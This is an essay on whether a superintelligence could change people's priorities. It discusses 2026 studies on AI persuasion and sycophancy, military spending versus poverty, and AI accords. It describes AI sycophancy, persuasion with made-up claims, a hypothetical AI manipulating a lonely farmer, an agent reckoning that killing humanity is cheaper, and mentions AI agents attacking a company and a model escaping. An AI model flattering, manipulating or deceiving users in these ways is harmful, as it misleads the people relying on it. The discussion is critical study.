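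Gawdat expects 12 to 15 years of misery, starting in 2027, while stupid leaders command superintelligent machines. Competition would then force those leaders to hand decisions to AI. He thinks this would save us, because human stupidity is the problem and a superintelligence would avoid waste.

The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold question whether AI would be safe if it shared human values, as people usually recommend, because humans are "far from reliably human-friendly". We find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers, and we could not trust a machine that had learned from us that some suffering doesn't matter. They conclude that we should want machines that surpass us ethically as well as cognitively. Such machines might guide us to a much better world.

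Unlike Gawdat, Price and Vold don't expect this to happen by itself. Somebody would have to tell the machines what to look for, but people are confused about their own ideals, and different communities disagree. Even if that worked, machines might stop people from behaving badly so smoothly that nobody noticed the restrictions, and they ask whether we want to live in a "well-curated moral zoo".

Jamie Metzl, who writes about the future of technology, thinks AI could help people live more morally. In *Why I Co-Authored a Book with ChatGPT* (Metzl, 2026), he describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5 to draw on all of humanity's religious and philosophical traditions to produce the ten rules that would lead to the most love, peace, mutual respect and justice "if sincerely followed by all people". The model's list starts with compassion and dignity for every being, and includes truthfulness, generosity,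 forgiveness and harmony with nature. Metzl's book, *The AI Ten Commandments* (2026), names GPT-5 as its co-author.

Most people already accept nearly all of these rules, which limits how much they can learn from them. Metzl's prompt supplied the goals and asked the model to suppose that everyone would obey, and seeing that universal compassion would make the world kinder doesn't require much intelligence. The rules also leave hard cases open. A government that wants to protect the vulnerable from an invader may have to buy weapons, and the rules don't help it decide how many. A superintelligence might do much better with such cases, but GPT-5's answer is evidence only that a model can find common ground among moral traditions.

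In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) asks how a conscious superintelligence would judge us. He imagines that alien ships are due to reach Earth in 2040, and that the aliens have intercepted all our news and entertainment and scanned the whole internet. He asks whether we would go on broadcasting wars and petty quarrels or try to become better people before they arrived. Van Belle considers an alien invasion extremely unlikely, but he puts the chance of a similar situation with conscious AI in the next few decades at 20% to 80%, so he wants people to improve their behaviour now. On a sample scorecard, he gives humanity plus marks for investing in AI and a minus for how much it reflects on the moral issues.

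Van Belle does not assume that more intelligent machines are more moral. He suggests that a superintelligence might treat us well, hoping that its more powerful successor would treat it the same way, though he admits that no empirical evidence supports this or his other principles. His scorecard also shows a problem with trying to please an outside judge. It rewards people for helping to create superintelligence, which benefits the judge whether or not it benefits people. The judge might also have misleading evidence. Van Belle notes that most people behave well most of the time, but someone who knew us only through news and films would get a much darker impression.

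### What each proposal would change

These writers describe several different ways in which a superintelligence might affect people's priorities.

| Route | What the superintelligence would do | What would change directly |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing costs | Show people what their choices cost by their own standards | What people know |
| Giving moral advice | Tell people what they ought to do | What people believe is right |
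| Judging from outside | Assess humanity, or lead people to expect that it will | What people gain by behaving well |
| Removing scarcity | Make goods so cheap that people needn't compete for them | What people have |
| Taking over decisions | Run budgets, companies and governments | What happens to people |

Showing people what their priorities waste fits the five premises best, because they can then draw their own conclusions from goals they already have. Moral advice requires more of them, and following it merely on the adviser's authority has its own dangers. An outside judge may motivate people only while they believe they are being watched. Van Belle also describes a deeper change that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict. If machines reason far better than we do, people may stop treating reason as what makes them special and care more about love, a good meal or a sunset.

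Gawdat hopes that machines will make nearly everything almost free, so that people could pick up a phone as hunter-gatherers picked berries. That might prevent a lot of harm without changing anybody's values. A man who steals bread to feed his hungry children will stop when they have enough to eat, but he will care about them just as he did before. But cheap goods can't satisfy someone who wants more than other people have. Bartlett objected that billionaires really want status, and that leaders would still fight for power if money no longer mattered. Gawdat replied that he expected more war.

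A superintelligence that took over decisions could change the world a great deal while hardly changing people's values. Suppose it runs a country's budget and moves money from tanks to vaccines. More children would live, which would be an enormous good. But value reform is a lasting change in what people and institutions treat as worth pursuing, and the citizens might want exactly what they wanted before. Similarly, a smoker who doesn't smoke on a long flight may light up as soon as he leaves the airport. The test of whether the citizens' values had changed is whether they would restore the old budget if they got the power back.

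Rules that restrict people sometimes change what they want. Price and Vold mention the lost freedoms to keep slaves, put children to work in factories and smoke in restaurants, and few people now want those freedoms back. A superintelligence in charge might have a similar effect over a generation or two, but its rule would not guarantee this. People might equally come to resent it or stop thinking about what they should want.

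Gawdat does not believe most people need reforming. He says they want to love their families and to be safe and happy, and that a few powerful people get in the way. On that view, AI would replace bad rulers, and everyone else could keep their current values.

### Whether an efficient machine would be kind

Giving a superintelligence this much power is attractive only if it would use the power well. Gawdat says that it will have our best interests in mind "by definition", because of what he calls the minimum energy principle. He argues that the universe tends towards disorder, that intelligence brings order to it, and that more intelligent beings waste less in doing so. Killing a million people would waste energy, explosives, money and people, so he concludes that a superintelligence would not want to. He thinks that if someone ordered it to get rid of most of humanity, it would eventually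 see that the objective was wrong.

The step from efficiency to kindness has the same gap as Rafizadeh's argument, since waste is relative to a goal:

waste = resources used − the least that would achieve the goal

Gawdat says, for example, that his own company would once have needed 350 developers and now has a handful of people and a lot of AI. Paying the other developers would be wasteful if the goal is to produce the software, but not if the goal is to give developers a living.

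An agent that didn't care about people could reason in the same way about everyone. A person who eats 2,000 calories a day uses energy at a rate of about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts in food alone. Gawdat counts what it would cost to kill people, but an efficient agent would also count what it costs to leave them alive. Suppose killing everyone costs *c* once, sharing the planet with them costs *k* a year, and people are of no use to the agent. If it plans *T* years ahead, killing them is cheaper whenever

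*c* < *k* × *T*

A machine that could last for thousands of years might have a very large *T*.

Bartlett put the objection more simply, saying that an efficient AI would not want him to have children because they would be an inefficiency. Gawdat answered that this follows only "if you assume that life is an inefficiency". He said that life makes more deer rather than killing the tigers to protect them. The tigers eat the weakest deer, and the tigers' dung feeds the trees whose leaves the deer eat. This answer assumes that the superintelligence would aim to spread life, a goal that does not follow from efficiency alone. Even with that goal, a superintelligence might keep the planet full of life while treating individual people as expendable, like the weakest deer in his example.

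Gawdat's own work suggests that he doesn't rely entirely on his principle. He is building an AI that helps people find and keep loving relationships, partly so that the machines in charge later will understand that people care about love. Gawdat can fairly claim that a superintelligence that already cared about people would waste less than we do in helping them.

### Armies and extreme poverty

Gawdat's main example of waste is military spending. He put it at $2.71 trillion in 2024 and said that 10% to 12% of this would end extreme poverty, but he gave no source for the percentages. *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives a total of $2.887 trillion for 2025, or 2.5% of the world's GDP. Spending rose for the eleventh year in a row, to the highest total SIPRI has recorded.

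*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), by Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues, estimates the cost of ending extreme poverty by giving money directly to poor households. People count as extremely poor if they live on less than $2.15 a day, at 2017 prices and adjusted for what money buys in each country. If governments knew exactly how far each household was below that line, they could pay the difference for about 0.08% of world GDP, or roughly $86 billion a year.

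But programmes don't know how much each family lives on. Household surveys typically reach between one person in 100,000 and one in 10,000, so programmes have to go by things officials can check, such as what a house is made of. Suppose two families of the same size live in identical houses, one on $1.65 per person a day and the other on $2.65. The poorer family needs another 50 cents per person a day to reach the poverty line of $2.15. A programme that goes only by houses has to pay both families, so it spends twice as much as it would if it knew which one was poor.

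After allowing for this, Sahoo and colleagues estimate that it would cost $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world GDP, to reduce extreme poverty to 1% of the world's population. They used surveys from 34 countries, home to 76% of the world's poorest people, and extrapolated to the rest. An earlier version by Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) used only 23 countries and arrived at roughly 0.3%, so the estimate has barely moved with more data. As a share of military spending, the cost is

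304 / 2,887 ≈ 10.5%

Gawdat's unsourced figure was therefore about right. Military spending rose 9.7% in 2024 and 2.9% in 2025 after inflation, so a 10.5% cut would return it to roughly its 2023 level.

The comparison has limits. If 1% of the world's population were still poor, that would be about 80 million people, so Gawdat was wrong to say that nobody would be poor. The payments would have to continue every year unless poor people's other income rose. In the countries that Sahoo and colleagues studied, the programme would cost 16% of GDP on average. Many of these countries would need money from abroad, and an inflow that large could push up their exchange rates. Gawdat also describes military budgets as money for things that explode, but SIPRI's total includes salaries, operations and research, and weapons are usually a minority of it.

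More importantly, the calculation does not show that anyone is wasting the 10.5%. Ukraine spent 40% of its GDP on its armed forces in 2025, and Ukrainians who want to remain independent have good reason to think this serves their goals. Alcohol may be a better comparison, because no enemy gains an advantage when a country drinks less. Sahoo and colleagues note that the world spends about 2.2% of its GDP on alcohol, eight times the estimated cost of nearly ending extreme poverty.

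There is some evidence that people want to end extreme poverty. Sahoo and colleagues reproduce a poll from early 2026 in which 73.5% of respondents in nine richer countries supported giving 0.5% of rich countries' GDP to the governments of poor ones. Rich countries could pay for the whole programme with 0.47%. Some respondents may not have meant it, since they gave up nothing by agreeing, and aid has fallen sharply since 2023. Yet even if only half of the supporters meant it, more than a third of people in these countries would have a goal that their governments are neglecting. The premise that people fail to serve their own goals looks plausible here, though nobody knows how much of the world's spending it applies to.

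A superintelligence might also make the programme cheaper, because perfect knowledge of who is poor would save more than $200 billion a year. Present technology is far from providing that knowledge. In Togo, a programme that used satellite images instead of household surveys would cost 18% more. A superintelligence could perhaps do much better, but it might need to know a great deal about people's private lives.

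### Four kinds of apparent waste

Exposing waste should work best when people are wrong about the facts. A hospital might keep paying for a knee operation that works no better than exercise because nobody has run a trial. The surgeons and the patients both want the patients to walk, so good evidence would give them a reason to stop. Gawdat's shoppers make a similar mistake if they pay extra for a difference they will never notice.

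People also fail to do what they think is best, which philosophers call weakness of will. In the same poll, 59.5% of respondents in the richer countries said they would give 0.5% of their income if everyone giving that much would be enough to end extreme poverty. For a woman who earns $40,000, that is $200 a year, or less than $4 a week. She may sincerely intend to set up the payment and never do it. An assistant that reminded her on payday and told her what the money would do might be all the help she needs. It might also fail, since most smokers keep smoking even though they know what it does to them.

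Collective traps are different, because people in them know the harm but would lose by acting alone. Suppose a dozen farmers draw water from the same underground source, and all can see that it is running dry. If one farmer pumps less, the others use what he leaves, and he loses part of his crop for nothing. Telling him how much the group is losing doesn't change his choice. He needs an agreement that binds everyone. An arms race can have the same structure. So can the competition for status that Bartlett described, because only one household on a street can have the biggest house, even if they all build bigger ones.

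Spending that looks wasteful may also reflect a real disagreement about values. A man may know what $304 billion would do for the world's poorest people and still think that his government should spend its money on its own citizens, in which case he is not failing by his own standards. A superintelligence could point out consequences he had overlooked, but if he had considered them all and still disagreed, it would have none left to show him. A moral realist can say that he is mistaken about what matters, but convincing him of that would take a moral argument, which he could reject even if he understood every figure.

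Wants that come from advertising are harder to classify. Suppose a woman learns that she wants a new phone mainly because of an advertising campaign. If she then loses interest, learning this has corrected something like a factual error. If she still wants the phone, Gawdat can call the want artificial, but he hasn't shown that she is wasting her money by her own standards.

One military budget can contain all four kinds. Generals may overestimate an enemy's missiles. A minister may know that a base is useless but keep putting off the fight over closing it. Two neighbouring countries may each buy tanks because the other does. Some of their citizens may simply value a powerful army more than foreign aid. SIPRI's total does not break spending down by kind.

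Showing people the cost is a direct remedy only for factual error and weakness of will, though it could sometimes help indirectly with a collective trap. If each neighbour wrongly thinks the other is planning to attack, correcting that mistake would remove part of the reason for the tanks. But if each is right to fear what the other would do with an advantage, accurate information may lead them to buy more.

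### Whether people would have reason to believe it

To recognise waste of this kind, a superintelligence would have to know people's goals, but what people say and what they do often conflict. The woman who says she would give $200 a year but never does may be weak-willed, or she may only have wanted to sound generous, and her bank statements would be the same in both cases. The machine could ask her more searching questions, or set up the payment with her permission and see whether she cancelled it after thinking it over. Even that test would be imperfect, because people tend to leave existing arrangements alone.

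Giving people good reason to believe the result could be harder. A superintelligence might be so persuasive that its success in convincing someone was hardly evidence of anything. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the machine would convince her 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Once it has convinced her, the chance that the claim is true is only

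0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

Suppose she can run a test that true claims pass 95% of the time and false ones only 5%. If the claim passes, the chance that it is true rises to 95%. People would therefore need ways to check what a superintelligence told them, however convincing it sounded.

Some claims about waste are easy to check. A government that doubts the value of giving poor people cash can try it in some villages and compare them with others. Sahoo and colleagues cite research in rural Kenya which found that village economies grew by $2.50 for every dollar transferred. The claim that a country could safely halve its army is much harder to test, because the country would have to halve it and wait, and might be invaded if the claim were wrong. Military spending, the example Gawdat relies on most, is therefore one of the hardest cases to demonstrate convincingly.

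People would also want to know who controlled the machine. Gawdat advises listeners to "follow the money" and ask what a speaker stands to gain. They could reasonably apply the same test to an AI whose owner would profit from its advice. Agreement among AI systems from rival companies would make the advice more credible, but if the systems had learned from much the same text, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it might seem.

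There may also be little left to expose in the cases these writers mention most. SIPRI publishes figures on world military spending every year, and the ministers who set budgets already know that the money could help the poor. A superintelligence could still show the figures to citizens who had never seen them and answer their objections. It might discover more waste in areas nobody has examined, such as common medical treatments that do no good. Doctors could stop prescribing a useless drug as soon as they learned of the problem, whereas governments may be unwilling to cut military spending until rival countries do the same.

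## Whether people and governments would change their priorities

Value reform requires lasting change, so the third premise of the argument, that people would be moved, needs more than evidence that AI can win arguments. If a superintelligence showed a man how much he spends on cars he hardly drives, he might agree completely and keep the cars, or sell one that week and buy another in the spring. Most experiments, however, have measured opinions just after a conversation.

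### Changing minds

The best evidence on opinions comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typed messages back and forth with a persuader for about a quarter of an hour, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. Compared with that group, agreement with the proposal rose by these amounts:

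| Persuader | Average rise, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Leading competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The human persuaders included four world champion debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Even so, 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

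The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect that a persuader had made things up when more of its claims were false. A dishonest superintelligence could use this kind of persuasion to hide waste just as well as an honest one could use it to expose waste.

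Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A superintelligence could talk to people every day instead of once, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

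An earlier experiment had more lasting results. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had believers in conspiracy theories discuss their beliefs with GPT-4 Turbo, a now long-outdated OpenAI model. The model gave each person evidence against their particular theory. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Costello and colleagues corrected the data in September 2026, which reduced the number of participants from 2,190 to 2,094 but left the estimate at about 20%. Changes in factual beliefs may last longer than changes in political opinions, or two months may have been too soon to see them reverse.

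A 20% fall would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so she would still think the theory more likely true than false. The psychologist Robbie Sutton notes in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants went on believing. He compares conspiracy theories to junk food, which leaves people hungry, and thinks participants still had the longings that drew them to the theories. This is a serious problem for the value-reform argument, because people's values are probably closer to those longings than to their beliefs about who shot President Kennedy.

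Later work suggests that the evidence matters more than who presents it. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, in which the conversations worked equally well whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the method to beliefs with much older roots. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, also led by Costello, which found that language models can effectively persuade people to believe conspiracy theories too.

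### From opinions to conduct

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could change what people did with money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which told them what donations achieve. Others talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude by 21 pence.

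About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second gift, although the first conversation had changed what people gave on the day it took place. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also much easier than giving up part of a salary.

A standing order might have kept the donations going, and Save the Children would have welcomed them just as much. But the donor might have been giving out of habit, without caring any more about children abroad than before.

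Moral argument can sometimes change conduct without AI. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes were assigned to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The meat group read an article, could watch a short video and discussed the subject for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

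The researchers then looked at what 476 of the students had bought with their campus dining cards, which the students did not know anyone was studying. In the meat group, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%. In the charity group it stayed at 52%. If the lesson convinced an extra 14% of students, and all of them gave up meat while nobody else changed, meat purchases would fall by

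0.14 × 52 ≈ 7 percentage points

This matches the actual fall, though more likely a larger number of students each ate a little less meat. Many students probably still bought meat they thought it was wrong to eat.

Other studies have found the same effect. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer gave another 730 students a philosopher's argument for vegetarianism and showed half of them film of factory farms. Faunalytics reports that the students thought worse of factory farming, pledged to eat more plant-based food and changed what they bought. Jalil and colleagues (2020) also found that students bought less meat after learning about the ethics of eating it.

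These studies are the most encouraging evidence for the third premise, because an hour of ordinary teaching changed real purchases. But Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that the team had chosen meat partly because students' attitudes to it are variable and unstable. Changing was also easy, since students could choose a different dish from the same dining hall. A person who learned that her whole career did little good would have to give up far more to act on it. The first study's purchase records covered only one semester, so they can't show whether the students had come to care more about animals or just had the lesson fresh in their minds.

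### AI that agrees with its users

The AI systems in these experiments were told to persuade people. An ordinary chatbot asked for moral advice may respond quite differently. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, by Landes, Francis and Everett, as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance. If so, it matters what the AI advises, and current systems tend to flatter users or agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy.

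Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum had decided that all of these writers had behaved badly, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

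The team then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or one that was willing to disagree. Those who used the sycophantic AI felt about 25% more in the right than the others, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view.

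This experiment measured what people intended to do, not what they did. It also compared two kinds of AI with each other, so the sycophantic one may have made people stubborn, the other may have made them more willing to apologise, or both. If the second AI did make people more willing to apologise, that gives some reason to hope that an honest superintelligence could improve people's conduct. In another of the experiments, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. A superintelligence that people considered impartial could therefore do more harm by flattering them than a chatbot does now.

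An AI can mislead people by agreeing with them even if everything it says is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how this works. Suppose a woman is trying to guess a rule for choosing numbers. She thinks it is equally likely that the rule allows only even numbers or any number at all, and in fact it allows any number. An AI that wants to support her idea about even numbers shows her 4, 10 and 16. Three random numbers would all be even only one time in eight, so if she assumes the AI chose its examples fairly, the chance that only even numbers are allowed should seem to her to be

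1 / (1 + 1/8) ≈ 89%

Seven in eight fairly chosen examples would have included an odd number, which would have shown her at once that her idea was wrong. In the paper's experiment, people who worked with a chatbot's default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident on average. A minister who asks for evidence that his favourite programme works could be misled in the same way, even if everything he reads is true.

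Developers can reduce sycophancy. Chrobak (2026), reporting on Cheng's work for Stanford, says that the team made models less sycophantic by modifying them, and that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. The harder problem is that people may not like the result. In the experiments in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people thought an objective AI was less respectful than an ordinary AI and two deliberately sycophantic ones. The objective AI also didn't change their opinions more often, although on average it moved them further towards disagreeing with the statement under discussion than the ordinary AI did.

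A company that sold a more critical AI adviser might lose customers to a company that sold a more flattering one, even if both knew that honest advice was better for people. A superintelligence could presumably tell useful criticism from needless insult and word it so that people would listen, but its owners would still have to want it to criticise their customers.

### Why two countries keep spending

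Even if people changed their priorities, governments might not be able to follow. Take two neighbouring countries that are each deciding whether to build more tanks, at a cost of 3 points. If only one country builds them, it gains an advantage worth 5 points and its neighbour loses 5. If both build them, the advantages cancel out and each country has paid 3 points for nothing. In each cell of this table, the first number is country A's result and the second is country B's:

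| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| A builds | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 3 by building and 5 by holding back. A therefore does better by building in either case, and so does B. Both build and lose 3, although each would prefer that neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if a superintelligence convinced both governments with a proof that the tanks are a waste, the payoffs in the table would stay the same, so each government would still do better by building.

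The proof would matter if it changed how much the governments thought they were giving up. A government that valued the vaccines it could have bought at more than 5 points would stop building tanks even if its neighbour didn't. But it would have to care more about those vaccines than about gaining an advantage over its neighbour or protecting itself from its neighbour's advantage. Few governments that fear invasion are likely to make that choice.

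AI could help more by checking whether countries keep an agreement. Suppose both promise to hold back, and an inspection system catches a cheat with probability *q*, early enough for the other country to build its own tanks. A country that cheats then gets 2 if nobody notices and −3 if somebody does. Cheating doesn't pay if

2 × (1 − *q*) − 3 × *q* < 0

This is true when *q* is above 40%. More generally, if the advantage is worth *a* and the tanks cost *c*, the chance of detection has to be greater than 1 − *c*/*a*.

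Each country also has to believe that the other will keep its word, because a country that holds back while its neighbour cheats may not find out in time. In this example, holding back is the better choice only if a country thinks the chance that its neighbour will do so too is above

(2 − 2*q*) / 3*q*

If inspections catch half of all cheats, each government has to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will comply. If they catch 80%, being about 17% sure is enough, so better inspections can make up for a lot of mistrust. If cheats who were caught faced a penalty worth more than 5 points, inspections that caught only 20% of them would deter cheating.

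A superintelligence might search satellite images for hidden factories far more thoroughly than human analysts can. It might also inspect a secret base and report only whether it broke the agreed limit. A general might tolerate this more readily than a visit from foreign officers. But both countries would have to trust the inspector, and neither would trust one that the other had built. Collecting a fine for a violation would be harder still, because a great power could refuse to pay. An AI could force it to pay only if governments had already given the AI power over them.

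By the same formula, an agreement about AI itself would be especially difficult. If a government thinks that a lead in superintelligence would be worth 100 times what it costs, the chance of detecting cheating has to be above 99%. Computer programs are also easier to hide than tanks, so an agreement would probably have to limit large data centres, which are at least as hard to hide as tanks.

### What changed in 2026

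Governments and companies have already made some changes in response to the prospect of superintelligence, mostly because they fear what AI might do. Nobody has yet shown them a better use for their money and asked them to act on it. Their response is therefore only a partial test of the fourth premise, that institutions would change too, but it gives some idea of how quickly they can act.

On September 29, about two and a half months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a single page. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the results.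 *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The promises have since become more definite. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The board committees will also aim to meet by the January date. Outside auditors should make it easier to catch a company that takes risks, but under the accord a committee of the company's own board is responsible for making sure the problems are fixed. The accord also doesn't cover developers who never signed it.

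Governments are relying on more than promises. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, is investigating several leading AI companies and expects to make their executives testify. The White House has set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. It also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which affects only terminology.

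The clearest step between countries so far is a dialogue on AI between the United States and China, which Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as agreeing to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could do some good even if neither side changes its goals. If an American model escaped and broke into Chinese computers, a quick and credible explanation might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack.

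Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate on keeping AI under human control. Such a promise may be easy to keep, because neither leader is likely to want a machine to start a war without him, but it would be very hard to check whether an officer had thought about a machine's advice before approving it.

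Neither country has stopped competing. Three days before the meeting, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres from which Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the agreement on military decisions would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Trump also said at the summit in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation". Xi has called for more international cooperation on AI, but that would also suit China because it is behind in chips.

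The heads of AI companies are in much the same position as the two countries with their tanks. Amodei, Altman and Wang have all called for some kind of restraint since September. They may be sincere, since each could prefer that everyone slowed down and still lose by slowing down alone. Amodei recognises this in his proposal, which calls for companies to coordinate and governments to cooperate. The companies' response to the auditors they have promised to hire by December 31 will be a better test of their priorities than these public calls. If an auditor reports that a profitable model is unsafe and the company withdraws it while its rivals keep selling theirs, the company will have given up something it wanted.

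## Whether the new values would be better, and whose they would be

The fifth premise of the argument is that if a superintelligence persuaded people to change what they pursue, and their governments followed, the new priorities would be better than the old ones. Asking people afterwards would not settle this, because they would judge the change by their new values. For example, they would be just as pleased with the change if they had come to love conquest rather than their neighbours.

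An AI aligned with the values people have now may only repeat them instead of criticizing them. But if it does criticize them, people have no agreed test for telling moral insight from a malfunction. If merchants in an eighteenth-century slave port had built an AI and aligned it with their own values, it might have told them how to keep more of their captives alive on the voyage, but it would never have told them to stop. If it had condemned the trade, they would have decided that it was broken and repaired it. They would have been wrong, but a superintelligence that told people today to stop having children might really be broken.

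Past moral progress doesn't show that the new values would be better. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, grants that attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have improved. But modern people were always likely to prefer modern values. Pressure can also produce a sincere change in values. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Some improvements came about because the victims campaigned for themselves, which animals such as chickens can't do.

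The value-reform argument avoids part of the dilemma because it relies on ends that people already hold. A hospital doesn't need new values to drop a useless knee operation. But Forethought argues that people agree about health and wealth largely because both help with almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of both, people have to choose how to use them. One person may want endless bliss and another may want to achieve things, and they couldn't decide between these aims just by identifying wasteful spending.

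### Judging the machine's reasons

People could ask a superintelligence for the reasons behind its values and judge those reasons one at a time, rather than accept or reject the values as a whole. Some mistakes are obvious once somebody points them out. For example, a man may believe that animal pain matters, that pigs on farms are in pain, and that nothing that happens on those farms matters. He can see that these beliefs conflict no matter who points it out.

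Logic doesn't tell him which belief to give up, though. He may stop eating pork, or he may decide that animal pain matters less than he thought. Long arguments are also hard to check. If a woman judges each step correctly 99% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, the chance that she judges all of a 50-step argument correctly is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

With 500 steps it is below 1%. A computer can check every line of a formal mathematical proof, but no program can check whether a moral premise is true.

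Some reasons might depend on ideas that people don't have. Forethought asks readers to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. He would know about writing and secrets, so he might understand part of the explanation in an afternoon and more after some years. People could probably understand part of a superintelligence's reasoning too, but they would have to decide whether to trust it on the rest.

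### Reasons, deference and manipulation

Suppose a superintelligence concludes that a farmer should stop keeping his hens in cages. He has kept them that way for thirty years and sees nothing wrong with it.

It could show him its reasons by playing recordings of his hens, pointing out signs of distress he would recognise in his dog, and asking why the hens' distress should matter less. He might think about this for a week, find no answer he believes, and open the cages.

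Or the AI could simply tell him that cages are wrong. It has always been right about his accounts and blood pressure, so he opens the cages without asking why. This is moral deference, which means accepting a moral claim because of who makes it rather than because one understands the reasons.

It could also manipulate him into opening the cages. It works out that he has been lonely since his wife died, and it tells him every evening that she would have been ashamed of him. It has no evidence of this and says it only because it will work.

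For now, the hens are equally well off in all three cases, but the farmer is not. If he understood the reasons, he can apply them to the ducks he buys next year, and he can object if the machine later recommends something cruel. If he deferred, he has to ask again about the ducks, and he would put the hens back if a new owner had the machine recommend cages. If it manipulated him, he would probably be furious to find out, and the same method could have led him to build more cages. Giving him reasons is the best of the three, but it is not perfectly safe, because he hears only the reasons the machine selects.

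Deference is sometimes sensible, as when a man who knows he has a bad temper asks his sister whether he was unfair to someone and accepts her answer. People also defer to doctors, but a patient can find out whether a doctor's other patients recovered. Nobody can check how often a moral adviser has been right without already knowing the right answers. The farmer can learn little about the machine's moral judgement from its record with accounts and blood pressure. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise exists and that machines could have it. If the farmer defers to the machine, he acts as if he understood hens better. The paper quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that using AI to act as if one were cleverer is easier than becoming cleverer.

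### Designs for a moral adviser

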